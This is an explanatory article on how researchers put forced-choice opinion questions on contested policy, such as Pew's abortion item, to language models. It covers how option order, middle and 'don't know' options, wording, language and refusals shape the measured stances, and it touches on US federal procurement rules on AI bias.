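# Asking language models forced-choice questions on contested policy: how answer options and refusal shape the result

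## What a forced-choice opinion question is and why it is put to language models

A forced-choice question has a fixed set of answers, from which the respondent must pick one. Pollsters have long used such questions to measure public opinion. Since about 2023, researchers have also put them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to find out where the models stand on disputed issues such as abortion, gun control and taxation. They send a model the question and the permitted answers, record which answer it gives, and treat the side that answer takes as the model's stance.

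The answer is easy to record but less safe to treat as the model's stance, because the result depends on the researcher's choices, such as how to order the options and whether to let the model decline. A model that picks "legal in most cases" from a list may also write something quite different when a user asks about abortion in ordinary conversation.

### One question and its parts

One question will serve as the example at every step. It comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, which asked it most recently in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185 Politics January Survey* (2026). The trend figures that Pew prints beside the new results go back to an ABC News and Washington Post poll of July 1995. Here it is as a prompt, the text that a person or a program sends to a model:

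```
Do you think abortion should be:

A. Legal in all cases
B. Legal in most cases
C. Illegal in most cases
D. Illegal in all cases

Answer only with the label.
```

The first line is the question. The four answers are the options, and all are substantive because each takes a position on the issue. The letters A to D are the option labels. The last line is the forcing instruction, which tells the model it must pick an option.

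Pew wrote the question and the options. The letters and the last line are additions for the model, and the last line changes the task substantially because Pew's respondents are free to skip the question. Pew also reverses the list for some respondents, who read "illegal in all cases" first. The list has no middle position and no opt-out option (a listed answer such as "don't know" or "prefer not to say"), so anyone with mixed views has to choose either a "legal" answer (A or B) or an "illegal" one (C or D).

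In practice, forcing instructions are often wordier. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, staff at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots and ended each prompt with "make sure you answer with one of the options above". They took the wording from a 2024 analysis by the researcher David Rozado. When a chatbot declined, they repeated the instruction up to five times. Nearly all the chatbots complied after one or two repeats.

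### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, or a single character such as "B". At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. With the abortion prompt, the first token of the reply largely determines whether the model picks an option or declines to answer. If the token is "B", the model has picked an option, but if it is "I", the reply will probably continue with something like "I don't take positions on abortion".

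A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 makes likely pieces even likelier, and a temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the most probable piece. The table applies the formula to invented probabilities, which the column for temperature 1 shows unchanged.

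| First piece of the reply | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| B | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| C | 6% | 15% | 19% |
| D | under 1% | 5% | 11% |
| I (the start of a sentence that declines) | under 1% | 5% | 11% |

The model is the same in all three columns. A researcher who asked once at a low temperature would most likely get B and might conclude that the model strongly favors it. Another who asked a hundred times at temperature 2 would get B about 37 times and a reply with no choice about 11 times.

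Real chatbots also give different answers between runs. Brookings collected three replies to each question and used the most frequent one. Replies from Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab built to be conservative, differed between runs on 42.5% of the questions. Using only the most frequent reply hides this variation, a limitation Brookings acknowledged.

"I" appears in the table because of how the model was trained. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. At this stage, it may continue the abortion prompt with a letter or with another survey question, because both are common in documents that contain survey questions. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies. This turns the model into an assistant, which treats the prompt as a request. It also often makes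 the model less likely to give opinions on contested politics. Roughly speaking, this later training moves probability from the four letters to openings like "I", and a forcing instruction moves some of it back.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. The probability of each answer letter then depends on that reasoning and can change from one run to the next.

### Replies that pick no option

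A non-answer is any reply that picks none of the substantive options. Non-answers come in several forms, and it matters which one a researcher gets.

In a refusal, the model declines to give an opinion, for example by saying "I don't share personal views on abortion." Google's Gemini did this throughout the tests by Brookings, replying that as an AI it has no political beliefs or personal preferences, even after repeated prompting.

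A neutral reply engages with the question but takes no side, as in "I'm neutral on whether abortion should be legal." When the question asks for a number, a neutral reply can be the midpoint. One of the Brookings quizzes asked for ratings of Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, and nearly every chatbot either gave both parties 50 or did not respond. These paired 50s are hard to classify because they fit the format, and a scoring program will count them like any other opinion.

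The model can also present both sides without choosing: "Supporters of legal abortion stress a woman's control over her own body, while opponents stress the life of the fetus." This tells the user more than a refusal does, but it may still favor one side through the order of the arguments or the space each one gets. If the researcher has added an opt-out option, such as "E. Prefer not to say", the model can return the letter E, which follows the instructions but is still a non-answer.

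Some replies are hard to classify as answers or non-answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, refused far more often than its predecessor in the Brookings tests. When it did select an option, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary and made only because the user insisted. For the abortion question, such a reply might read "B, but only because you require a choice." This counts as an answer because it picks an option, and a program that reads only the letter will not record the reservation. Arya returned "agreeStrongly" where the quiz offered "Strongly agree". A human reader can see what was meant, but a strict program would find no match and might record a non-answer.

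### Why researchers borrowed the method from polling

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 1,498 Pew questions into OpinionQA, a test set for language models. They gave three reasons for using polls. Experts choose the topics and word the questions carefully, each question comes with answers from real people in known demographic groups, and the multiple-choice format fits into a prompt with hardly any change.

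Asking a model is also quicker than polling people. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* reports that 8,512 of the 9,302 people Pew sampled from a standing panel responded to the January 2026 poll, and that the fieldwork took a week. A short program can put the same question to a model hundreds of times in an afternoon. The answers are also easy to score, because a letter needs no interpretation, whereas a person or a second model has to judge which side a written paragraph takes.

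Forced-choice questions also allow comparison, because every model, and each successive version of one model, can receive an identical question that the public has already answered. Pew Research Center reported in January 2026 that 23% of US adults chose legal in all cases, 37% legal in most, 28% illegal in most and 11% illegal in all, while 2% gave no answer (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Researchers put survey figures like these into the same formula as model percentages, such as the 20, 55, 15 and 5% of the invented model above, but the two measure different things. Pew's 37% is a share of people, each of whom chose once, while the model's 55% is the chance that one program returns B on one run. Santurkar and colleagues used the phrase "LM opinions" only for brevity, and wrote that they did not regard models as having opinions of their own.

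The human figures also depend somewhat on how the survey is conducted. When Pew asked the question by telephone in July 2019, 3% of respondents said they did not know or refused to answer. In an online survey that began the following week, 1% left it blank.

### Who uses the results

Academic audits, such as OpinionQA, an early example, mostly measure whose views a model's answers resemble. Think tanks and newspapers tend to look for change over time, or for a gap between a company's promises and its product. Brookings tested whether chatbots had moved to the right with the change of government in Washington, and found a clear shift only in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The shift appeared on one of the two quizzes Brookings used; on the other, Grok still scored on the left. Brookings also cites a New York Times test in which Grok's answers moved to the right on more than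 half of the political questions between the May and July 2025 versions.

Not all press tests of "political bias" use forced choice, and headlines seldom make clear which do. The Washington Post asked chatbots for 30-word written answers, which a reporter then coded, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

Developers also test their own models, though the best-known published evaluations rely on written replies. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses prompts that range from neutral to emotionally charged and tests for faults such as personal opinions and lopsided coverage. Anthropic has compared six models using pairs of prompts that make matching requests from opposite political sides. Brookings reports that OpenAI objects to the quizzes because they rarely resemble what people ask a chatbot.

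### The US executive order and how agencies apply it

Government buyers joined this audience in 2025. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, covers the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to answer factual questions truthfully and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's replies, except where the user has prompted the judgment or has ready access to it.

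In December, the director of the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum telling agencies to write both principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their purchasing procedures by March 11, 2026. Vendors must at least provide a usage policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints about biased output. Agencies may also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that use prompt pairs on political topics. The memorandum does not require a forced-choice test or any other particular test. It lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it, and it exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it there where practicable. Hickok (2026) criticised it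 for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's common purchasing, issued its own contract clause in the autumn of 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the clause, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers. GSA kept the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and to suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon stayed closer to the order.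 *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract language for enforcing the principles.

Forced-choice questions could enter federal purchasing through automated assessment, since a program can score a letter without human help. They would fit the rules poorly. If a model is told to answer only with the label and returns B, its answer is a judgment the user prompted, which the order exempts, and is hard to call unsolicited. But GSA's list also includes bias in general and "other factors determined by the Government", so an agency that wanted to rely on such a test could probably justify doing so.

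### The steps of the procedure

1. Choose the question and settle its wording.
2. Write the options, and decide whether to include a middle position or an opt-out option.
3. Put the options in order and attach the labels.
4. Decide whether to forbid refusal, and word the forcing instruction.
5. Send the prompt, usually many times, and read an answer from the probabilities, the label or the text.
6. Count the non-answers, by kind.
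7. Combine the answers to many questions into a score.
8. Check the score against what the model writes in ordinary use.

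## Choosing the question and its wording

A researcher who asks a model Pew's abortion question can compare its reply with the American public's answers. A question from another source allows a different comparison, and a small change in wording can reverse the model's reply.

### Where questions come from

| Source | Example | What a model's answers can be compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
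| National opinion poll | Pew's abortion question | The public, and groups within it | Fits one country; the model may have seen the results in training |
| Voting-advice questionnaire, which matches voters with parties before an election | Switzerland's Smartvote | Parties and politicians who answered the same items | Fits one election; some parties agree with more statements than others |
| Political orientation test | The Political Compass Test | Other scores on the same test | The test's designers decide which answers count as left or right |
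| Real ballot measure | A Swiss referendum | The result, and what each party recommended | Accepts only yes or no; the model may remember the result |
| The researcher | One statement in two versions | The model's answers to the other version | No human answers, unless the researcher also runs a survey |

The Political Compass Test is the best-known orientation test. It has 62 statements, such as "All authority should be questioned", with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option (D'Avenia and Basile, 2025, *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*). It gives an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, preferred voting-advice questionnaires. These ask about practical policies, and the parties' own answers show which side a reply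 falls on, so nobody has to classify it in advance.

In one collection of 239 statements from seven European countries, left-wing and centre parties tended to agree with the statements and right-wing parties to disagree. A model that answered "agree" to everything would therefore appear to support the left or centre.

### A questionnaire and a ballot compared

Studies of political bias often treat a result from one source of questions as a model's general leaning. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this assumption by giving models two sets of Swiss questions.

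The first set was Smartvote's questionnaire for the 2023 parliamentary election. Its 75 questions include whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Each prompt was in German and included arguments for and against, and the model had to answer "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no". Barmettler dropped eight questions about dividing up a budget and compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament.

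The second set was 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Barmettler gave nine leading models of early 2026 text from the official booklet that Swiss voters receive, and required a yes or no answer. The models received each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and at three lengths: a short summary, the summary with background, and the full text with both sides' arguments. This produced 5,094 replies. The main analysis uses the short German version and excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave no clear yes or no to 98% of those prompts, leaving eight models.

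The two sets gave different results. For each of the eight models, Barmettler ranked the six main parties from left to right and correlated that order with how often the model agreed with them. A value of −1 means agreement falls with every step to the right. The average was −0.77 on the Smartvote questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, where most models agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. The models were 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre party on Smartvote, but 22 points closer to the Centre party on the referendums.

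A model's place on the questionnaire also did not predict whether its votes would lean left or right. The correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.55), meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that strong more than half the time. This result does not support inferring a model's votes from its questionnaire score, but with only eight models, the test could easily have missed a moderate positive relationship.

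Barmettler prefers the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but withdraw support when a concrete bill states its costs. The contrast between abstract and concrete is weaker than this explanation suggests, since a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is a specific proposal. The answer scale also changed from four options to two. Barmettler replies that this change would lower agreement overall but could not reverse its direction.

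A more serious worry is that models may be repeating referendum results from their training data. GPT-5.4's votes matched the real outcome 97.9% of the time. Barmettler found no significant drop in the match rate for referendums held after a model's release, though there were few of these, and argues that memorised results could not explain the move to the centre. But a model that only repeated past results would agree most with the parties that usually win, and in Swiss referendums those are often the centre parties.

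Grok 4.20 voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large in 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where it was the conservative one. Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. Barmettler calls this aversion to change, but a habit of answering "no" to any question would produce the same results. The study cannot distinguish the two because it never reversed a ballot so that "no" meant change. Either way, a left-right score for these models would mostly reflect how many proposals had yes as the progressive answer and how many had it as the conservative one.

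### The language of the question

Some models' answers to the referendum questions also depended heavily on the language of the text. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, but Llama 4 Maverick did so on only 58.3% and Mistral Large on 50.0%. Llama answered yes to 54% of the proposals in French and 94% in Italian.

Mistral's share of yes votes rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Part of that rise comes from missing answers. Mistral gave no usable reply to 42% of the Romansh prompts, and counting those as no votes would lower the share to about 48%. The differences between languages do not follow the known divide between German-speaking and French-speaking voters, so Barmettler attributes them to how the models process each language.

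Testing a question about abortion in English supports claims only about English prompts. The result may well carry over to Spanish for some models, but the researcher has to test that.

### General principles and specific cases

Pew asks about abortion in general. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asks whether a legal abortion should be possible in each of six situations: the baby has a serious defect, the woman's health is in danger, she became pregnant through rape, she is poor, she is unmarried and does not want to marry the father, or she is married and wants no more children. In some years it also asked whether abortion should be possible if "the woman wants it for any reason".

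Logically, anyone who accepts abortion for "any reason", the seventh item, should also accept it in the six specific situations. Smith (1981), in *Contradictions on the Abortion Scale*, found that 14.4% of those who accepted "any reason" had rejected at least one of the situations, usually poverty or another social reason. Smith concluded that most of them were moderate opponents of abortion who had not taken "any reason" literally.

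The same gap limits what a model's answer to Pew's question can show. Suppose a model accepts abortion after rape and for medical reasons but rejects it for the three social reasons. It could choose B, "legal in most cases", or C, "illegal in most cases", depending on what "most cases" means. Only the specific items would show which reasons the model accepts.

The details of a specific question also affect the answers. Weese, Lo and colleagues (2020) note in *How does inclusion of gestational length and order effects impact factor structure* that people often answer abortion questions differently when told how far the pregnancy has advanced, and that the order in which a survey presents the stages can also change their support for abortion.

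### Loaded words and built-in premises

People on opposite sides of the abortion dispute use different words for the same things. The invented statements "States should be free to pass pro-life laws" and "States should be free to pass anti-abortion laws" refer to the same laws, but supporters of those laws prefer the term "pro-life".

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, measured the effect of such changes on ten models and ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote matched statements that differ only in contested vocabulary. In one pair, one statement proposes British military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" after an "unprovoked invasion", and the other proposes it to "the Kiev regime" after a "special military operation". The models answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

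Answers moved towards the side whose vocabulary the statement used. On abortion, which the study covered in the United States and Australia, the average gap between the two wordings was 0.85 points in the multiple-choice format and 0.57 in free text. Across all topics, changing the wording moved the multiple-choice answer across the midpoint in 24.0% of pairs for the seven open-weight models (those that anyone can download) and 7.3% for the three closed models. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna's answer crossed the midpoint in 20.9% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 both stayed below 1%, so researchers cannot assume that loaded words will have little effect on a new model because they have little effect on a competing one.

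The study acknowledges that the paired expressions are not exact synonyms. "Unprovoked invasion" makes a claim about who was at fault, so a model that answers the two versions differently may be responding to that claim as well as to the tone.

The same study also tested premises, or claims that favour one side. One premise about immigration was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and an opposing one was that immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from Americans. After reverse-scoring one side's premises, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found an average multiple-choice gap of 0.76 points for open-weight models and 0.66 for closed ones.

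These gaps are harder to interpret than the vocabulary results, because a person could consistently accept both immigration statements. In 19.9% of topic-country combinations, the open-weight models on average agreed with both sides' statements, and these cases made up 38.0% of the gap. For closed models, the figures were 8.7% and 16.3%. A general tendency to agree accounts for part of the apparent premise effect. It affects the vocabulary pairs much less, because both versions propose the same policy and extra agreement raises both scores.

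### Agreement with a statement and its opposite

Survey researchers call this readiness to agree acquiescence, and people show it too. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe an experiment that gave two comparable groups opposite statements about crime. In one group, 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions. In the other, only 43.2% disagreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. If the form of the question had no effect, the two figures would have been about equal.

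To test a model for acquiescence, a researcher needs a statement and its true negation. Pew's options convert badly. Someone who wants abortion legal in all cases might agree that it "should be legal in most cases", because all includes most, or disagree because most is too few. A single situation from the General Social Survey works better:

```
1. Abortion should be legal when a family cannot afford another child.
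2. Abortion should not be legal when a family cannot afford another child.
```

The researcher puts each statement in its own prompt and asks for "agree" or "disagree". An answer that supports legal abortion scores +1, and one that opposes it scores −1.

| Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Scores | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Disagree | +1, +1 | Support for legal abortion in this case |
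| Disagree | Agree | −1, −1 | Opposition to it |
| Agree | Agree | +1, −1 | Acquiescence, no stance |
| Disagree | Disagree | −1, +1 | A tendency to disagree, no stance |

A model that agrees both that abortion should be legal and that it should not be has contradicted itself. A researcher who had asked only one of these questions would have reported support for legal abortion or opposition to it, depending on which one they asked. Because the model gave the same answer when the statement was reversed, its answers don't show its position on abortion. The researcher should report this result separately, because the two scores add up to zero even though the model has not taken a moderate position.

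A model that agrees with both a statement and its negation may be acquiescent, but it may also have overlooked the word "not" or favour whichever option comes first. One pair of statements cannot distinguish these causes, but pairs on other topics can help. A model that overlooks "not" will agree with both versions of some statements and disagree with both versions of others, whereas an acquiescent model will agree with both versions of almost every statement. Reversing the order of "agree" and "disagree" tests whether the model favours the first option.

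Repeated runs let the researcher estimate the size of the tendency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with statement 1 in 80% of runs and with statement 2 in 60%. These figures add up to 140%, where a consistent respondent's would add up to 100%. If acquiescence inflates both equally, it adds 20 points to each, and the corrected figures are 60% for legal abortion and 40% against.

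Older models had a lot of trouble with negation. Ceron and colleagues reworded and negated their statements and compared six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with six students. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of answers always match, about 0 when they match only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they tend to be opposite. The students scored 0.90 on rewordings and −0.69 on negations, as consistent respondents should. The largest Llama 2 model nearly matched them on rewordings, at 0.89, but reached only −0.36 on negations, and the two smallest models were at about −0.1. All these models are long out of date, but the results still show that a model can pass a rewording test and fail a negation test, so a rewording test cannot replace a negation test.

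Models can also lean towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Rewording the English questions so that "no" replaced the second option raised the number of answers for that option by between 31% and 203%. When the prompt asked "Do you disagree...?", which reversed the meaning of "no", four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version, so the bias was towards the word rather than its meaning. Grok's and Mistral's referendum votes may have a similar cause, although Braun found no clear pattern in German, the language of Barmettler's main analysis.

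A researcher can avoid the agree/disagree format by offering two opposed statements and asking which is closer to the model's view, though the order of the statements can still affect the answer. The content of the alternative also needs care. Kalton and Schuman report that adding "or oppose" to "Do you favour...?" usually changes people's answers little, while spelling out a rival position often changes them a lot, in some cases because it brings in a new issue.

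### Earlier questions in the same prompt

An earlier question can change how people answer a later one. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% called Bill Clinton honest when his name came first and 57% when it followed Al Gore's. Similarly, Smith cites experiments in which fewer people supported abortion in general after being asked about abortion in the case of a birth defect. The suggested reason is that some people say yes to the general question with such a case in mind, but take the question to be about other reasons if they have already answered for that case separately. Kalton and Schuman describe early follow-up work in which the effect seemed to disappear when unrelated questions were placed between the two.

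A researcher can keep earlier questions from affecting a model's later answers by asking each question in a fresh prompt, provided that the software stores no memory of past conversations. *SCBO* (2026) reports that simulated surveys usually ask one question per prompt, but proposes asking questions in batches instead. In a batch, the model's later answers can depend on its earlier ones. That may help when the aim is to imitate one person's set of answers, but it complicates a test of the model's own answer to each question.

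Asking several questions in one conversation can change a model's answers, and the effect varies by model. In *CAPE* (2025), which kept earlier answers in the model's context, reordering a personality questionnaire changed the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, while those of two GPT models stayed stable. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), many ratings from GPT-5 and three other OpenAI models changed when the prompt asked for them together instead of separately. Neither study covers political opinion, so the size of the effect on a question about abortion remains unknown.

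Even irrelevant text can influence a model's answers. D'Avenia and Basile placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each Political Compass statement and had small models reply in free text. Some paragraphs about music or household objects shifted the scores consistently in one direction. One reply contained the words "As a sink", as if the model were the object in the article.

### Rules for writing an item set

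1. Decide on the comparison first, and take the questions from a source that supplies it. Copy the wording exactly, because the human figures belong to that wording.
2. Give each issue several items, with at least one general principle and several specific cases, and report the two kinds separately.
3. Put one claim in each statement. "Abortion should stay legal because bans drive it underground" asks about a policy and a fact at once.
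4. Describe disputed things plainly, as in "laws that restrict abortion". To study loaded words, write the item in both vocabularies and report the gap.
5. Write a negation for every important statement, and have a few people confirm that nobody could sensibly agree with both.
6. Balance the set so that "agree" and "yes" favour each side equally often. Then score an imaginary respondent who always agrees and one who always says no. If either comes out with a political position, the set needs more work.
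7. Ask in every language that the conclusions will cover, and have native speakers check the translations.
8. Put each question in a fresh prompt with nothing else in it. If questions must share a prompt, vary their order and publish the orders used.

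## Writing the answer options: number, middle position and "don't know"

A model told to pick from a list can only give an answer that is on it. A model that picks "legal in most cases" from Pew's four options might have picked a middle position or "don't know" if the list had included either. Survey researchers have measured how adding these options changes people's answers, and two studies have tested similar changes on models.

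### Opt-outs and middle positions in surveys of people

The American survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran the classic experiments, published as a book in 1981, in which they put different versions of a question to comparable groups. One question was about how courts deal with criminals. In its plain form, 6.8% of respondents said they did not know. When the question ended "or don't you have enough information about the courts to say?", 29.0% chose that option, according to the publisher Rosenfeld Media. Survey researchers call such an ending a "no opinion" filter.

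The filter changed the answers of more than a fifth of respondents, but the figures don't show which version of the question is better. Someone who says "don't know" may never have thought about the courts, in which case the filter removes a guess. Others have an opinion but prefer to keep it private or don't make the effort to recall it, and then the filter loses a real answer.

Schuman and Presser also tested middle positions, such as keeping marijuana laws "the same as now" instead of making them stricter or less strict. *Middle alternatives revisited*, a British study that reviews this work, reports that more people took the middle position when the question offered it. These people came from the other answers in roughly equal proportions, so the balance between the two sides hardly changed. "Don't know" answers fell by only 2 percentage points on average, which could be chance. Two other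 studies found small shifts in the balance, but in no consistent direction.

A middle option such as "the same as now" is a policy position, but "neither agree nor disagree", the usual midpoint today, also fits a person with no opinion. In 2008, interviewers in Britain asked people about the European Commission, nanotechnology and genetically modified food, then asked those who chose a neither/nor answer what they meant. Between 69% and 84% of them said they had no real opinion. Listing "don't know" in a second survey did not reduce the number of neither/nor answers. The researchers chose obscure topics on purpose, so the share would probably be smaller for abortion. They recommend keeping a midpoint but giving it a better label.

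*Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, by O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic, also found a benefit from offering a middle option. In a 1992 European survey about science and technology, the option reduced random error in the answers without changing their validity.

### Two studies that changed the options for models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, took questions from Pew and wrote second versions, using five changes known to move people's answers:

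- rewording the question to invite agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that...?")
- asking whether to forbid something instead of whether to allow it
- reversing the options
- removing or adding a middle option
- adding "don't know" to a scale that already had a middle

As a control, they also misspelled the questions in three ways that do not affect people's answers. This gave 2,578 pairs of questions. Nine models answered each version 50 times at temperature 1: Llama 2 in three sizes, each before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant, plus Solar, a modified Llama 2, and two versions of GPT-3.5. They left out GPT-4 because it seldom gave a valid answer.

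No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's for all five changes, and every model's answers shifted significantly after some of the misspellings. The assistant versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the original versions to changes in wording but more to spelling mistakes. So if a model's answers shift after a researcher adds an option, the new option may not be the reason. Testing a misspelled version of the question too shows how much the answers shift when the meaning stays the same.

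People are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. The three original Llama 2 models showed the largest shifts, 42 to 60 points in the opposite direction. However, "yes" was option A in both versions of the question, so a model that always chose A would shift 100 points in that direction. These models may have favoured the letter A or the word "yes" without responding to the word "forbid".

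*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. The study put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, a multi-country poll, to nine newer models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, four Llama 3 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and small models from the Mistral, Phi, Qwen and Yi families. Each model answered the original and eleven altered versions of every question, 25 times each, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. The alterations included reversing the options, removing "don't know", adding or removing a middle option, misspelling words and paraphrasing. Every prompt required the model to pick an option and return only its label.

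The same group has since built these alterations into a software package, described in *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025). *QSTN* restates the World Values Survey results without retesting them. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures show what changing the options can do, but not how much it would change a current model's answers.

### Two options or a scale

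A question with two options records only which side a reply takes, while a scale also records how far it goes, and the researcher can merge the scale's points afterwards. When Pew asked about abortion, 23% said it should be legal in all cases and 37% said legal in most, for a total of 60% on the "legal" side. A yes-or-no poll could not have separated the two groups.

Adding points to a scale can make answers less reliable. *Middle alternatives revisited* summarises research in which people answered three-point scales less reliably than two-point scales, and seven-point scales least reliably of all. Four-point and five-point scales were about equally reliable.

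Rupprecht and colleagues found that longer scales also made most models less stable. They counted how often a model gave exactly the same distribution of answers before and after a change. When they removed "don't know", Yi-1.5-6B's distribution stayed the same on 84% of the four-point questions but only 15% of the ten-point ones. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure rose from 52% to 85%. The measure is harsh on long scales because it counts a move from 7 to 8 as a failure, just like a move from 1 to 10. The finding is therefore only a weak reason to prefer four or five points. Matching the scale used to collect the human figures is a stronger reason to choose a particular length.

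### A middle position

A scale with an even number of points has no middle. When Tjuatja and colleagues removed the middle option from scales, six of the nine models more often chose moderate answers, such as "somewhat favor" or "somewhat oppose". Survey researchers expect the same of people. The increase ranged from 12 percentage points for the largest original Llama 2 model to 26 for its assistant version. These figures combine the moderate answers from both sides, so they don't show whether both increased equally. If most of the extra answers to a question about abortion were "legal in most cases", removing the middle option would make the model look more liberal.

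Offering a middle option has its own drawback, because some models seem to favour it. In the World Values Survey interviews, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B consistently moved towards the centre when the scale had a midpoint. Kreutner and colleagues report that six of nine models favoured the middle on five-point scales, and eight of nine did on eleven-point scales. They compared each model with one that spreads its answers evenly, but a model with mild views would also choose the middle of five points more than a fifth of the time.

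A middle position can also be a compromise with content of its own. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 307 moral dilemmas to 15 models and to human participants, first with two opposed options and then with four. The added options were a compromise that kept something from each side and an option that reframed the problem, for example by bringing in a person the original options ignored. They shuffled the options for the models to limit position effects.

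| Who chose | Who wrote the added options | Compromise | Reframed | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 34.8% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| People | GPT-5 | 37.8% | 24.5% | 62.2% |
| 15 models | People | 25.9% | 15.0% | 41.0% |
| 15 models | GPT-5 | 52.1% | 29.9% | 82.0% |

A model picking at random would choose one of the two added options 50% of the time. The models chose them well over 50% of the time when GPT-5 had written them, and less than 50% when people had. GPT-5's preference for its own writing cannot fully explain this gap, because models from other companies showed a similar one. The two sets of options came from different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap, although people chose the added options about equally often in both sets.

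Models often choose a compromise when one is offered, but how often may depend on who wrote it. If a researcher asks a chatbot to write "a reasonable middle option" on abortion, the results could reflect models' preference for that chatbot's writing rather than for the compromise itself.

### An opt-out option

An opt-out makes non-answers easy to count, but it also lets the model avoid questions it would otherwise have answered. The table shows the share of World Values Survey interviews in which each model gave no substantive answer, because it either chose "don't know" or gave a reply with no valid label.

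| Model | "Don't know" listed | "Don't know" removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.6% | 3.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without a "don't know" option, most of the models' non-answers turned into opinions. The change was largest on questions about elections, where the share of interviews with no substantive answer fell to zero from 91.3% for Qwen, 50.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37.3% for Gemini. A researcher who had never listed "don't know" would have recorded an opinion from Qwen in every interview on elections, and the data would not have shown that the model usually declined when it could.

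The place of the opt-out in the list matters too. When Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the order of the options, putting "don't know" first, Qwen chose it in 6.0% of interviews instead of 29.0%.

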